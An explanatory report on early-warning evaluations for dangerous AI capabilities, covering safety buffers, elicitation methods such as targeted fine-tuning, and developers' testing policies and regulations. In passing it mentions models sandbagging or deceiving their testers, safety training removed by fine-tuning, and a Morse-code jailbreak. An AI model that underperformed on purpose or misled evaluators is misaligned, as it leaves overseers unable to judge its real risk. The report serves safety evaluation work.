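# Early-warning evaluations for catastrophic AI capabilities during training, and the case for fine-tuning models to elicit them

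## What an early-warning evaluation is and what it measures

An early-warning evaluation tests whether an AI model is getting close to a dangerous capability, ideally before the model has it. Dangerous capabilities here are those that could enable mass harm, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks without human guidance. AI developers run these tests on their own models, often while still building them, because a developer that learns of such a capability only after release has little time to improve its security or restrict access.

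An early-warning evaluation estimates how far a model is from a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its developer would need stronger safeguards. Most large developers have published policies that describe these thresholds, though the names differ (Google DeepMind's term is "Critical Capability Level"). The idea recurs across the 12 company policies that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

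### Training and checkpoints

Developers build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, in stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of general-purpose AI. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a lot of knowledge but is not yet good at following instructions.

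Post-training makes the model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and the training process rewards good attempts so that similar ones become more likely. The reward can reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers also teach the model to refuse harmful requests during post-training. They usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

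Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can test any of them. A checkpoint from early in pre-training may fail a question simply because it has not learned to answer questions. For this reason, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, cautions that a benchmark may reveal little before fine-tuning. At that stage, a developer can instead measure how well the model predicts the next word in, say, a collection of scientific papers. Safety training may hide what a finished model can do. For cyber risks, the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes testing before developers apply any safety measures, again once safeguards are in place, and once more as near to release as possible.

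The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, and less from making models larger. A developer can now raise a model's abilities considerably without a new pre-training run, so a result from one checkpoint may go out of date quickly.

### Capability and propensity

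Early-warning evaluations measure capability, which is what a model can do. This differs from propensity, which is what the model tends to do. A model that can write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) but declines whenever a user asks for one has the capability and a low propensity to use it.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation, for practical purposes, as one that yields an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of risk in a particular setting. This bound is much harder to establish than an ordinary exam result, because the tester needs to know the most that anyone could get out of the model, not just how it performed on the day of the test.

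A refusal is not evidence that a model lacks a capability, because safety training makes the model decline but can leave the underlying knowledge in place. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. Even attackers with few resources can get around refusals with basic fine-tuning or with jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat safety training. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, could also train the refusals away. A tester who marks every refusal as a failed task is therefore measuring the effect of safety training as well as the model's skill.

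### The steps of a test

An invented example makes the sequence easier to follow. Its numbers are illustrative only.

The developer begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what steps they would take and where they would get stuck without help. Suppose a criminal group with little technical training wants to shut down a regional electricity company. The developer's security experts think the group could trick an employee into opening a malicious file, but would then hit a bottleneck because it lacks the skill to get from that office computer to the company's critical servers.

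The next element is the capability threshold, which in this example might be "the model enables people with limited cybersecurity training to take over a well-defended company network." The Frontier Model Forum found that most of its member companies' cyber thresholds either resemble this one or concern a model that carries out an entire attack by itself. Many thresholds contain a word like "significant" or "meaningful", which leaves much to judgement.

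The developer cannot test the model on a real electricity company, so it uses 40 capture-the-flag challenges as an easier proxy. These are hacking puzzles in an isolated environment, where the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. They range from easy to hard, because if all of them were very hard, scores would stay near zero until the model was already dangerous. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises testing both at the critical level and within some margin of it. The experts estimate that a model at the capability threshold would solve 24 of the 40 puzzles, or 60%.

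Much depends on that estimate, and it is unreliable. A puzzle gives the model an explicit goal that a real attacker would have to work out, and published solutions may be in the training data. Cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks, are more realistic, though they may leave out human defenders.

The developer then has to get the model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation, and record a score. It compares that score with an alert threshold, which is set below the capability threshold. Reaching the alert threshold triggers closer study or preparation. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety buffer. If the alert threshold is 16 puzzles, or 40%, the buffer is 20 percentage points.

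How large should the buffer be? In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), alert thresholds allow for the progress a model might make before its next full assessment. METR (2024) gives a further reason for a margin: more post-training could unlock abilities that the test missed, whether the developer does that training or an outsider does it with stolen weights. A rough rule combines these considerations:

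*buffer ≥ (monthly progress × months until the next test) + elicitation gap*

The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test shows and the ability better elicitation would show. If models improve by 2.5 points a month and the next test is six months away, progress alone could use up 15 of the 20 points. The remaining five points have to cover the elicitation gap.

Finally, the developer decides how to respond to the result. If it is below the alert threshold, development continues until the next test. If it is above, the developer might run harder tests, bring in outside experts and prepare safeguards. A model can cross the alert threshold without reaching the capability threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that a Google DeepMind model crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but, in the company's assessment,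 remained below the capability threshold. If closer study shows that a model is still far from dangerous, Google DeepMind may move the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards.

Now suppose the developer in the example simply types each puzzle into a chat window. The model solves eight of 40, or 20%, and nobody raises an alarm. Some of its failures were refusals, and others came from having no way to run code. With the best available elicitation the same model would have solved 25, or 62.5%, which is above the capability threshold. The elicitation gap is 42.5 points, more than twice the whole buffer. This is a false negative: the test gives the all-clear to a model that has the dangerous capability. (A false positive is the reverse, as when a model scores well because it has memorised the solutions.)

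False negatives are difficult to count because they are discovered only when someone later finds a better method. Many months after GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, became available, researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, cites numerous cases of researchers finding hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. A high score is fairly good evidence that a model has a capability, provided it has not seen the answers, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent. The *Singapore Consensus* concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

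### Methods of elicitation

The size of the gap depends on how hard the testers try. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as multiplying training computation by five to twenty would have.

The weakest method is plain prompting. The tester describes the task in words, perhaps with a few worked examples, and takes the model's answer.

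A tester can also allow many attempts and count a puzzle as solved if any of them succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A model that succeeds 10% of the time with one attempt will therefore succeed about 65% of the time with ten. Whether this is a fair measure depends on the threat. A hacker can often see which attempt worked and keep trying after failures, but someone growing a pathogen in a laboratory may not be able to.

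Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. For a hacking test, it might include a command line, a file for notes and a loop that returns error messages to the model so it can correct itself.

None of this alters the model's weights, but making a helpful-only model does. The developer trains this version to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests. It is convenient because the same version works for tests in every domain. The training removes most refusals, but it may not bring out a skill that the model has rarely had to use, and it may not help if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on a few tasks.

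Targeted fine-tuning is further training on the tested capability or closely related tasks, done to measure the model at its best. In the example, the developer would gather several hundred hacking puzzles other than the 40 in the test. It could then train the model to imitate correct solutions, called demonstrations. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes this as the most widely adopted approach, and a strong one, since a small number of correct demonstrations can be enough to recover a hidden ability. But imitation has a drawback when the best strategy for a model is not the one a person would choose. Redwood Research notes that on one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Reinforcement learning avoids this drawback by rewarding the model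 for solving puzzles in whatever way it finds, but it requires a reward that the model cannot earn by cheating.

| Method, each added to those above | What changes | Invented score out of 40 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | The wording of the request | 8 (20%) | No alert |
| Ten attempts | The number of tries | 11 (27.5%) | No alert |
| Scaffolding | Tools, memory and feedback | 15 (37.5%) | No alert |
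| Helpful-only model | The weights, to remove refusals | 19 (47.5%) | Alert |
| Targeted fine-tuning | The weights, to bring out the skill | 25 (62.5%) | Above the capability threshold |

Targeted fine-tuning may teach the model a new skill instead of revealing one it already had. Keeping the training puzzles separate from the test puzzles reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because hacking puzzles have a lot in common. METR (2024) argues that a test should measure what a model could do with a plausible amount of further enhancement, because an attacker might modify it too. On that view, whether a realistic attacker could do the same training matters more than whether the training teaches a skill or reveals one. Redwood Research suggests judging this by comparing the testing team's labour and skills with the attacker's. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably more capable than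 any lone terrorist it stands in for, but the comparison is harder to make if the attacker is a government.

### Origins and the questions in dispute

The idea goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. They argued that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and, separately, for the propensity to use them. They proposed studying smaller models before a large training run, then testing the large model at regular intervals during it. They also wanted testers to bring out hidden abilities "by prompt engineering or fine-tuning". Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had already tested whether the models could spread and sustain themselves. Google DeepMind (2024)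 used the phrase "early warning evaluations" in the first version of its safety framework, in May of that year, and undertook to run the tests often enough to have notice before a model reached a threshold.

Few people in the field would object to this in outline, but there is disagreement about how much of it a developer should do. One dispute is over when and what to test. A developer could test at fixed intervals, measured in months or in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms and data, a rough scale of model progress), or wait until a model has changed materially. It must also choose which checkpoints and dangers to cover, and a full assessment of a model near a threshold can take a couple of weeks. The other dispute is whether the developer should fine-tune the model on the dangerous task before testing it, or whether good prompting and scaffolding suffice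 if the safety buffer is wide enough.

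## The case for fixed test intervals and fine-tuning at every test

One answer to both disputes is that a developer should set its test dates before training begins and fine-tune the model on the dangerous task on each date. The first company safety policies, in 2023, came close to committing developers to this. It is the most expensive way to run early-warning evaluations, and the argument for it starts from the claim that the tester stands in for anyone who could train the model further, as well as for customers. Thieves, people who download openly released weights and the developer's own engineers a year from now could all do so, and they may end up with something much more capable than the tester saw. Testing the finished product would be enough if the developer cared only about what customers could get out of it.

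### Why fine-tune before testing

The model in the electricity-company example solved eight of the 40 hacking puzzles with plain prompting and 25 after targeted fine-tuning. Someone who stole it would have no reason to stop at prompting, because fine-tuning costs very little compared with pre-training and the developer can't monitor or switch off a copy on someone else's computers. The developer should therefore use the higher figure to decide how well to guard the weights. The case for fine-tuning during tests is even stronger if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model and the developer can never take it back.

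Anthropic (2023) applied this reasoning to its definition of a dangerous model in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and placed Claude 2 at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, defined as succeeding at half of a listed set of tasks. A model also qualified if it could meet either criterion after further post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training bill, using the best elicitation techniques the company knew of, including fine-tuning.

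That 1% can serve as the tester's budget. If a model costs $100 million to train, the definition covers up to $1 million of further work, so a developer that has spent nothing on fine-tuning has hardly begun to check whether the model meets the definition. But the 1% is a crude way to represent an attacker, because it grows with the developer's spending rather than the thief's. For a $1 billion model it would be $10 million, which a state could find easily but many criminal groups probably could not.

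Refusals are another reason to fine-tune. Anthropic thought that an attacker could almost certainly remove a model's safety training within the same 1%, and concluded that this training was probably irrelevant to the model's level. The level also applied to a model that was dangerous at any point in training, including before it was taught to refuse. But a helpful-only model already deals with refusals, and making one requires no training on hacking or biology. The case for targeted fine-tuning also depends on the claim that ordinary post-training can leave a dangerous skill hard to reach even in a fully cooperative model. Companies train their models mostly on what customers will pay for, whereas an attacker would train on the attack. In the invented example, targeted fine-tuning raised the model's score from 19 puzzles to 25, which put it over the capability threshold.

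Fine-tuning serves a different purpose when a checkpoint comes from the middle of a training run. Anthropic warned that such a model may look weak because the slow or expensive stages of post-training have not happened yet, or because ability does not rise in step with computation partway through a run. A developer that tests on a fixed schedule will often test checkpoints like this. Without any fine-tuning, it may learn little except that the model is bad at following instructions. Fixed test intervals and fine-tuning at every test therefore depend on each other more than they first appear to.

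Even if nobody steals the model, its abilities can keep growing after release as engineers find better training methods and build better scaffolding around it. METR considers tests with fine-tuning especially relevant where users can fine-tune the model themselves, or where the developer may later get better at fine-tuning. Fine-tuning during testing gives a rough preview of what the model could do later. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if the company discovered that a released model could pass the tests for dangerous capabilities after all, it would stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. The company expected its safety buffer to make complete withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

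A fine-tuned model's score is a sensible guide to how tightly a developer should guard the weights, but it will often overstate what an ordinary customer could do through a monitored service without fine-tuning access. Anthropic made the same distinction in 2023. It assigned safety levels according to a model's underlying knowledge and abilities, but before releasing an ASL-3 model it would have outside experts attack the complete product, with safety training and misuse detection switched on. If customers could fine-tune the model, the experts had to be able to as well.

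### Why set the schedule in advance

A company faces the most pressure to skip a test when the test is most likely to reveal a problem. At that point it has a strong new model, competitors are close behind, and a full assessment could take weeks and lead to a pause. If staff can decide case by case whether a model has changed enough to need testing, they will decide with a launch date in mind. A rule that requires tests at fixed intervals of computation or time removes that decision. If the company publishes its results, outsiders can also check whether it tested on schedule.

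Companies often leave themselves discretion in the policies they publish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined 12 of these policies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They found that most companies hedge their promises about serious steps, such as halting development, with wording like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and that executives typically make the final decision. They gave such language lower scores because, they argue, a company should specify what it will do before the risk arrives, while other people can still examine the plan.

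A schedule also has a technical purpose. Developers train models in a few discrete sizes, and serious tests take time, particularly if they involve fine-tuning. A model can therefore pass a capability threshold before the results are in. Testing at known intervals limits how far past the threshold it can get. It also lets the developer work out how wide the safety buffer has to be, which is impossible without knowing when the next test will come.

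Most proposals trigger tests by both effective compute and calendar time, because models improve in two ways. The compute trigger catches gains from further training, but it can miss gains from a new fine-tuning method or better tools, which may add a lot of ability for very little extra computation. The calendar trigger is a stopgap for catching these. In a later version of its policy, which METR quotes, Anthropic explained that it counted months because it had no metric for the effect of such improvements.

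However, a company can put off a scheduled test, because it wrote the schedule and can rewrite it. To change its schedule under its 2023 policy, Anthropic had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body), get its board's approval, and publish the change before acting on it. Other companies have revised their policies less formally. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework and found that "would" had become "may" throughout, with no clear justification. They also found that Google DeepMind had made several of its capability thresholds less precise between versions. Neither change concerned test dates, but nothing would have stopped the companies from treating test dates the same way. xAI also released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the usual document for reporting test results), although it had promised in its framework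 to share them. A fixed schedule can still make a delay visible, so that the company has to explain it.

### The first commitments

Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to testing its models for the abilities of the next safety level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months. Anthropic proposed to estimate effective compute from measures such as how well the model predicts text it has not seen. If a company doubles the computation in a run and also adopts a method that makes each unit twice as productive, effective compute has risen fourfold and a test is due.

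The company aimed for a safety buffer of sixfold effective compute, wider than the fourfold interval between tests, so that training could continue while the tests ran. It committed to "mid-training fine-tuning and evaluations" and to using something close to its best elicitation techniques. The commitment on mid-training tests held "for now", and the company thought it might instead adjust the difficulty of the tasks to suit an unfinished model. It expected to be stricter at higher safety levels, perhaps by fine-tuning fully at every mid-training test and testing at every twofold increase in effective compute instead of every fourfold increase.

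The company also set out in advance how it would respond to a positive result. If it already had the safeguards for the next level, it would switch them on and continue training. Otherwise, it would pause and investigate. If the test proved overcautious, the company would develop new tests and revise its policy, but if the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards existed. If a model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights immediately and its senior executives would consider deleting them.

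OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed three months later. OpenAI planned to track four kinds of danger: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It would grade each from low to critical. It would test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough had occurred. The framework set no fixed calendar interval for tests, although the team responsible would report to the company's leadership and board every month.

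Of the early policies, OpenAI's had the most explicit commitment to targeted fine-tuning. To measure the "worst known case", the company would test base models with tailored prompts, as well as versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, with no safety measures in place. This was one of its reasons for tracking the dangers separately. Fine-tuning that brings out a model's hacking skill may not improve its biology, so a single fine-tuned model could not represent the worst case in every domain. OpenAI would then run the same tests with safeguards on. It would release a model only if the result with safeguards was medium or lower, and would use the result without them to decide how much security the weights needed.

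OpenAI gave no figure for a safety buffer and relied on forecasts instead. Its restrictions applied once a model reached a given risk level or the company predicted that it would. In one hypothetical scenario, staff discover a much better prompting technique and now project that a model in training will reach critical cybersecurity risk within six months. The company then stops developing the model until it has adequate safeguards. A forecast can give earlier warning than a buffer, but it relies on the judgement that a fixed rule is supposed to remove.

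Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company aimed, but did not commit, to test its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. It did not expect to have the framework fully in place until early 2025. The early-warning evaluations were supposed to leave an adequate margin before a model reached a threshold, but the framework did not specify how large the margin should be. "Fine-tuning progress" meant the improvements that the company makes to its models in ordinary post-training, so the three-month interval only determined when to test them again. Whether testers should fine-tune a model on a dangerous task was a separate question, and the framework listed better elicitation as future work.

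| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in effective compute that triggers a test | 4x | More than 2x | 6x (an aim) |
| Calendar interval | 3 months | None fixed | 3 months of fine-tuning progress (an aim) |
| Safety buffer | 6x in effective compute | No figure; forecasts also trigger safeguards | No figure |
| Fine-tuning for the test | Yes, including mid-training | Yes, with a version for each kind of misuse | Not specified |

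The differences in interval are larger than they look, because each interval is a multiple of the effective compute at the previous test. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, Anthropic would have had to stop for a test three times, OpenAI about six times and Google DeepMind twice, not counting any tests due after a set period of time. All three companies changed these terms in later versions.

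### Lighter tests far from a threshold

Fine-tuning for every danger at every test would be wasteful. Experts don't need to spend weeks establishing that a model that can barely write a working program can't take over a power company. Supporters of fine-tuning at every test can accept weaker methods for such a model, provided the developer is already running the full test, and running it well, by the time a model could plausibly reach a capability threshold.

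The safest way to cut the cost of testing is to use an easier version of the same test. A model that fails simple hacking puzzles will not solve hard ones, so the easy version triggers an alert first, and it also shows a weak model's progress more clearly. A developer can also use a different kind of test that is cheaper to run, but must then set the alert threshold low enough that the cheaper test is sure to trigger before the real one would. The less predictable the relationship between the two tests, the lower that threshold has to be.

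Weak elicitation is a riskier way to save effort, even with a wider buffer. In the invented example, a model at the capability threshold solves 60% of the puzzles when testers do everything they can, and the gap between plain prompting and targeted fine-tuning is 42.5 percentage points. A developer relying on plain prompting would have to set its alert threshold no higher than 17.5%, or seven puzzles out of 40. The model solved eight, so it would have triggered the alert. But to choose that threshold, the developer would have needed to know the size of the gap, which it could only have learned by fine-tuning a similar model. Fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning and basic tools can each raise scores a great deal, by amounts that are hard to predict, so a developer that leaves any of them out is mostly guessing how wide its buffer should be.

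Several companies have adopted staged testing. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that it might start with a simple multiple-choice test and go on to a thorough one only if the model did well. METR's collection of extracts from company policies includes other examples. Magic, a company that builds coding models, committed to running a full set of dangerous-capability tests once one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming benchmark, and to halting development if those tests were not ready by then. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that testers have found to be definitely below it. G42's rule saves a lot of work, but it assumes that two models with similar public scores would respond similarly to fine-tuning, and they may not.

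The standard is much higher near a threshold. Under METR's 2024 guidance, testers should allow for plausible further enhancement, which implies searching for the best result an attacker could reach. METR lists helpful-only training and targeted fine-tuning as separate techniques in its comparison of company policies.

Testers also need to read the transcripts of failed attempts, because some failures have nothing to do with ability. A model may find the hidden text in a hacking puzzle but submit it in the wrong format, or lose its network connection halfway through. A careful tester fixes such faults and runs the test again, or at least reports how common they were. Fine-tuning can't replace this work, because extra training won't repair a broken test environment. A developer that never reads the transcripts may mistake the resulting low score for a sign of safety.

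### Legal duties and current policies

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI keeps much of this approach. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and they can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code. In the passages that METR reproduces, the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers, for instance by sandbagging. The chapter lists fine-tuning as a suitable technique, along with prompt engineering, scaffolding, tools and extra computation at test time.

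Because the list only gives examples, a signatory could argue that it had met the standard without fine-tuning. That argument would be harder to make if competitors routinely fine-tuned their models and obtained higher scores. The phrase "state of the art" ties the duty to what the best testers are doing, so the duty could become stricter with no change to the text.

The Code requires a signatory to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that it can define by time, training compute, stage of development or several other measures. These evaluations do not have to meet the elicitation standard, but a full risk assessment does. A signatory must carry out a full assessment before it puts the model on the market, and again if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its case for the risk being acceptable. As a general rule, it must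 also do so at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, when it updates its report to the EU's AI Office. A signatory therefore has to test on a schedule and elicit thoroughly, but it does not have to do both at once while a model is still in training. Anthropic's promise to fine-tune checkpoints in the middle of a run went further.

California's Senate Bill 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Under the provisions that METR quotes, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When the developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. These provisions do not require a particular test interval or elicitation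 method.

One provision does mention three months, which was also Anthropic's interval in 2023. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This provision sets a deadline for reporting assessments but does not require new tests with full elicitation.

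The bill may still make a company's own schedule enforceable. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises to fine-tune and test its models every three months could presumably be in violation if it missed a date, but it would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to test "as appropriate". The bill therefore gives companies a reason to avoid the precise commitments that supporters of fixed schedules want.

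METR counted 12 company policies in December 2025. Seven addressed full elicitation (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon), and nine addressed the timing or frequency of tests. Both tallies include any policy that deals with the subject at all, and the wording varies a good deal.

Microsoft's framework comes close to the original idea because it mentions fine-tuning a model to improve its performance on the capability being tested, but its wording would also allow good prompting and scaffolding instead. G42 lists fine-tuning, prompt engineering and tool use as ways to overcome refusals and avoid underestimating a model. Anthropic's policy at the time set a minimum of basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals, and committed the company to considering what a realistic attacker could add. OpenAI gave fine-tuning as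 an example of what it would do if it were going to release a model's weights, which leaves out the possibility that the weights are stolen.

Fewer companies have kept fixed intervals. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. Microsoft runs a preliminary assessment during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment, and repeats it at least every six months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Only models that show frontier capabilities go on to a deeper assessment.

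### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored the same 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them unrelated to testing. Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Three of the criteria directly concern fine-tuning and test intervals.

A framework had to explain why the company's elicitation methods would reveal as much capability as a potential attacker could extract. For example, the company could test a helpful-only model or one fine-tuned for the task, and give details such as the amount of computation used for fine-tuning. The framework also had to set out a process for regularly repeating the tests with maximal elicitation, at intervals measured in both time and training progress, and give reasons for those intervals. The last criterion required it to explain how the company allows for later post-training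 enhancements, either in its methods of measurement or in the size of its safety margin. Scores ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary provision.

| Company | Elicitation | Test frequency | Allowance for later post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% |
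| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% or more on both elicitation and frequency. OpenAI had the best score for elicitation but zero for frequency, and Naver's scores were almost exactly the reverse. Half of the companies scored zero on frequency, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, although METR had counted all three as addressing it. The two results are compatible because a company can address timing without committing to the regular interval that Stelling and colleagues were looking for. Amazon, for example, undertakes to test "on an ongoing basis".

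The high marks for elicitation support targeted fine-tuning less than they seem to. OpenAI earned its 90% for describing several elicitation strategies with expertise, and its framework at the time mentioned fine-tuning only as an example for models whose weights it would release. A company could do well on this criterion with a helpful-only model and excellent scaffolding. The scores for post-training are probably more relevant, because a large part of the reason to fine-tune a model for testing is to account for what others might later do to it. No company got more than 50% for post-training, and seven got 10% or less.

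Stelling and colleagues also scored only the companies' written frameworks, not how they test in practice. They acknowledge that a company with careful habits and a vague framework would score lower than a careless company with a precise one. They also disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Anthropic scored 100% for test frequency with a policy that required a closer look at a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. That calendar interval was already longer than in 2023, and Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, after the scoring had closed.

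## The case for testing after material changes, with prompting and a safety margin

Anthropic kept its first fixed testing interval, three months, for about a year. In October 2024 it doubled the interval to six months so that a tight deadline would not rush its testers. A different view of early-warning evaluations starts from the same worry about rushed testing and concludes that a developer should concentrate on the models for which a test result could change a decision.

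The developer runs lightweight automated tests on almost every new version. It runs the full set, with outside experts and long tasks, when a model is materially stronger than the last one it examined or is about to reach customers. It tests a helpful-only model with good prompts, scaffolding and many attempts. Because it does not fine-tune a separate copy for each danger, it sets the alert threshold low enough for the safety margin to cover any capability that fine-tuning might have added. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all moved some way towards this approach since 2024.

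### Why test by change instead of by date

Models now improve too often for a testing timetable to keep up. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before, so the company releases better models more often than ever. For example, according to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI released new versions of two models while the July versions were still running in its coding tool, and assessed the August versions separately. With a three-month testing timetable, OpenAI could have released them untested. A compute trigger might also have missed them, since such updates probably need little extra training.

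A full assessment is also slow. Anthropic's revised policy allowed about a month for each one, and OpenAI's deeper studies can include laboratory work in biology. If a month-long assessment is required every three months, testers spend a third of the year on assessments even without fine-tuning. They also need time to write harder tests, because the old ones become too easy as models improve. Fine-tuning multiplies the work because each danger needs its own copy of the model. A developer that tracks four dangers and releases a version every month would need 48 fine-tuned copies a year, compared with 12 helpful-only ones.

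Most of that work would go into models that are far below a threshold. In the invented example, the capability threshold is solving 60% of the 40 hacking puzzles. Suppose a helpful-only model with scaffolding solves four, or 10%. Fine-tuning might add 15 percentage points, as it did for the stronger model in the example, and six months of progress at 2.5 points a month would add another 15. That comes to 40%, still well below the threshold, so weeks of fine-tuning would make the score more accurate without changing the decision.

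The rule for the size of the buffer also gives the highest alert threshold that a developer can safely use:

*alert threshold ≤ capability threshold − elicitation gap − (monthly progress × months until the next test)*

With the invented figures, and assuming that targeted fine-tuning closes the gap completely, the results are as follows.

| Elicitation in the test | Remaining gap | Highest alert threshold, tests every six months | Highest alert threshold, tests every month |
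|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 42.5 points | 1 puzzle (2.5%) | 6 puzzles (15%) |
| Helpful-only model, scaffolding, ten attempts | 15 points | 12 puzzles (30%) | 17 puzzles (42.5%) |
| Targeted fine-tuning | 0 points | 18 puzzles (45%) | 23 puzzles (57.5%) |

In this example, testing more often helps about as much as fine-tuning. Monthly tests of a helpful-only model allow an alert threshold of 17 solved puzzles, compared with 18 for fine-tuning and a test every six months. With plain prompting and six months between tests, the threshold would have to be a single solved puzzle, which nearly every model would reach. Supporters of this view therefore still insist on removing refusals and building proper tools.

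To estimate the gap, a developer could occasionally fine-tune one representative model and use the result until models or methods have changed substantially. OpenAI's "periodic deeper dives" are similarly meant to check that its less intensive tests are still accurate. OpenAI's examples include expert red-teaming and outside evaluations, but not fine-tuning.

A developer must also decide what counts as a material change. The Frontier Model Forum treats both planned increases in model size and the ease of reversing a deployment as relevant to the timing of tests. A developer that can quickly withdraw a model can run a lighter test than one about to publish the weights.

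### Anthropic's second version

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a light revision of the October 2024 text, divides testing into two stages. In the first, a preliminary assessment, the company checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one to go through the second, a comprehensive assessment. A model meets that standard if effective compute has risen fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods have accumulated. Otherwise no further testing is necessary, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, asks for it. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, so the six-month trigger would cover most gains from post-training.

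In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. This describes an attacker better than the figure Anthropic used in 2023, which was 1% of the training cost. Anthropic also had to identify the most likely routes to harm, test for the skills they require, and forecast how much scores might rise before the next round of testing. It assumed that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, so it tested versions without safety training.

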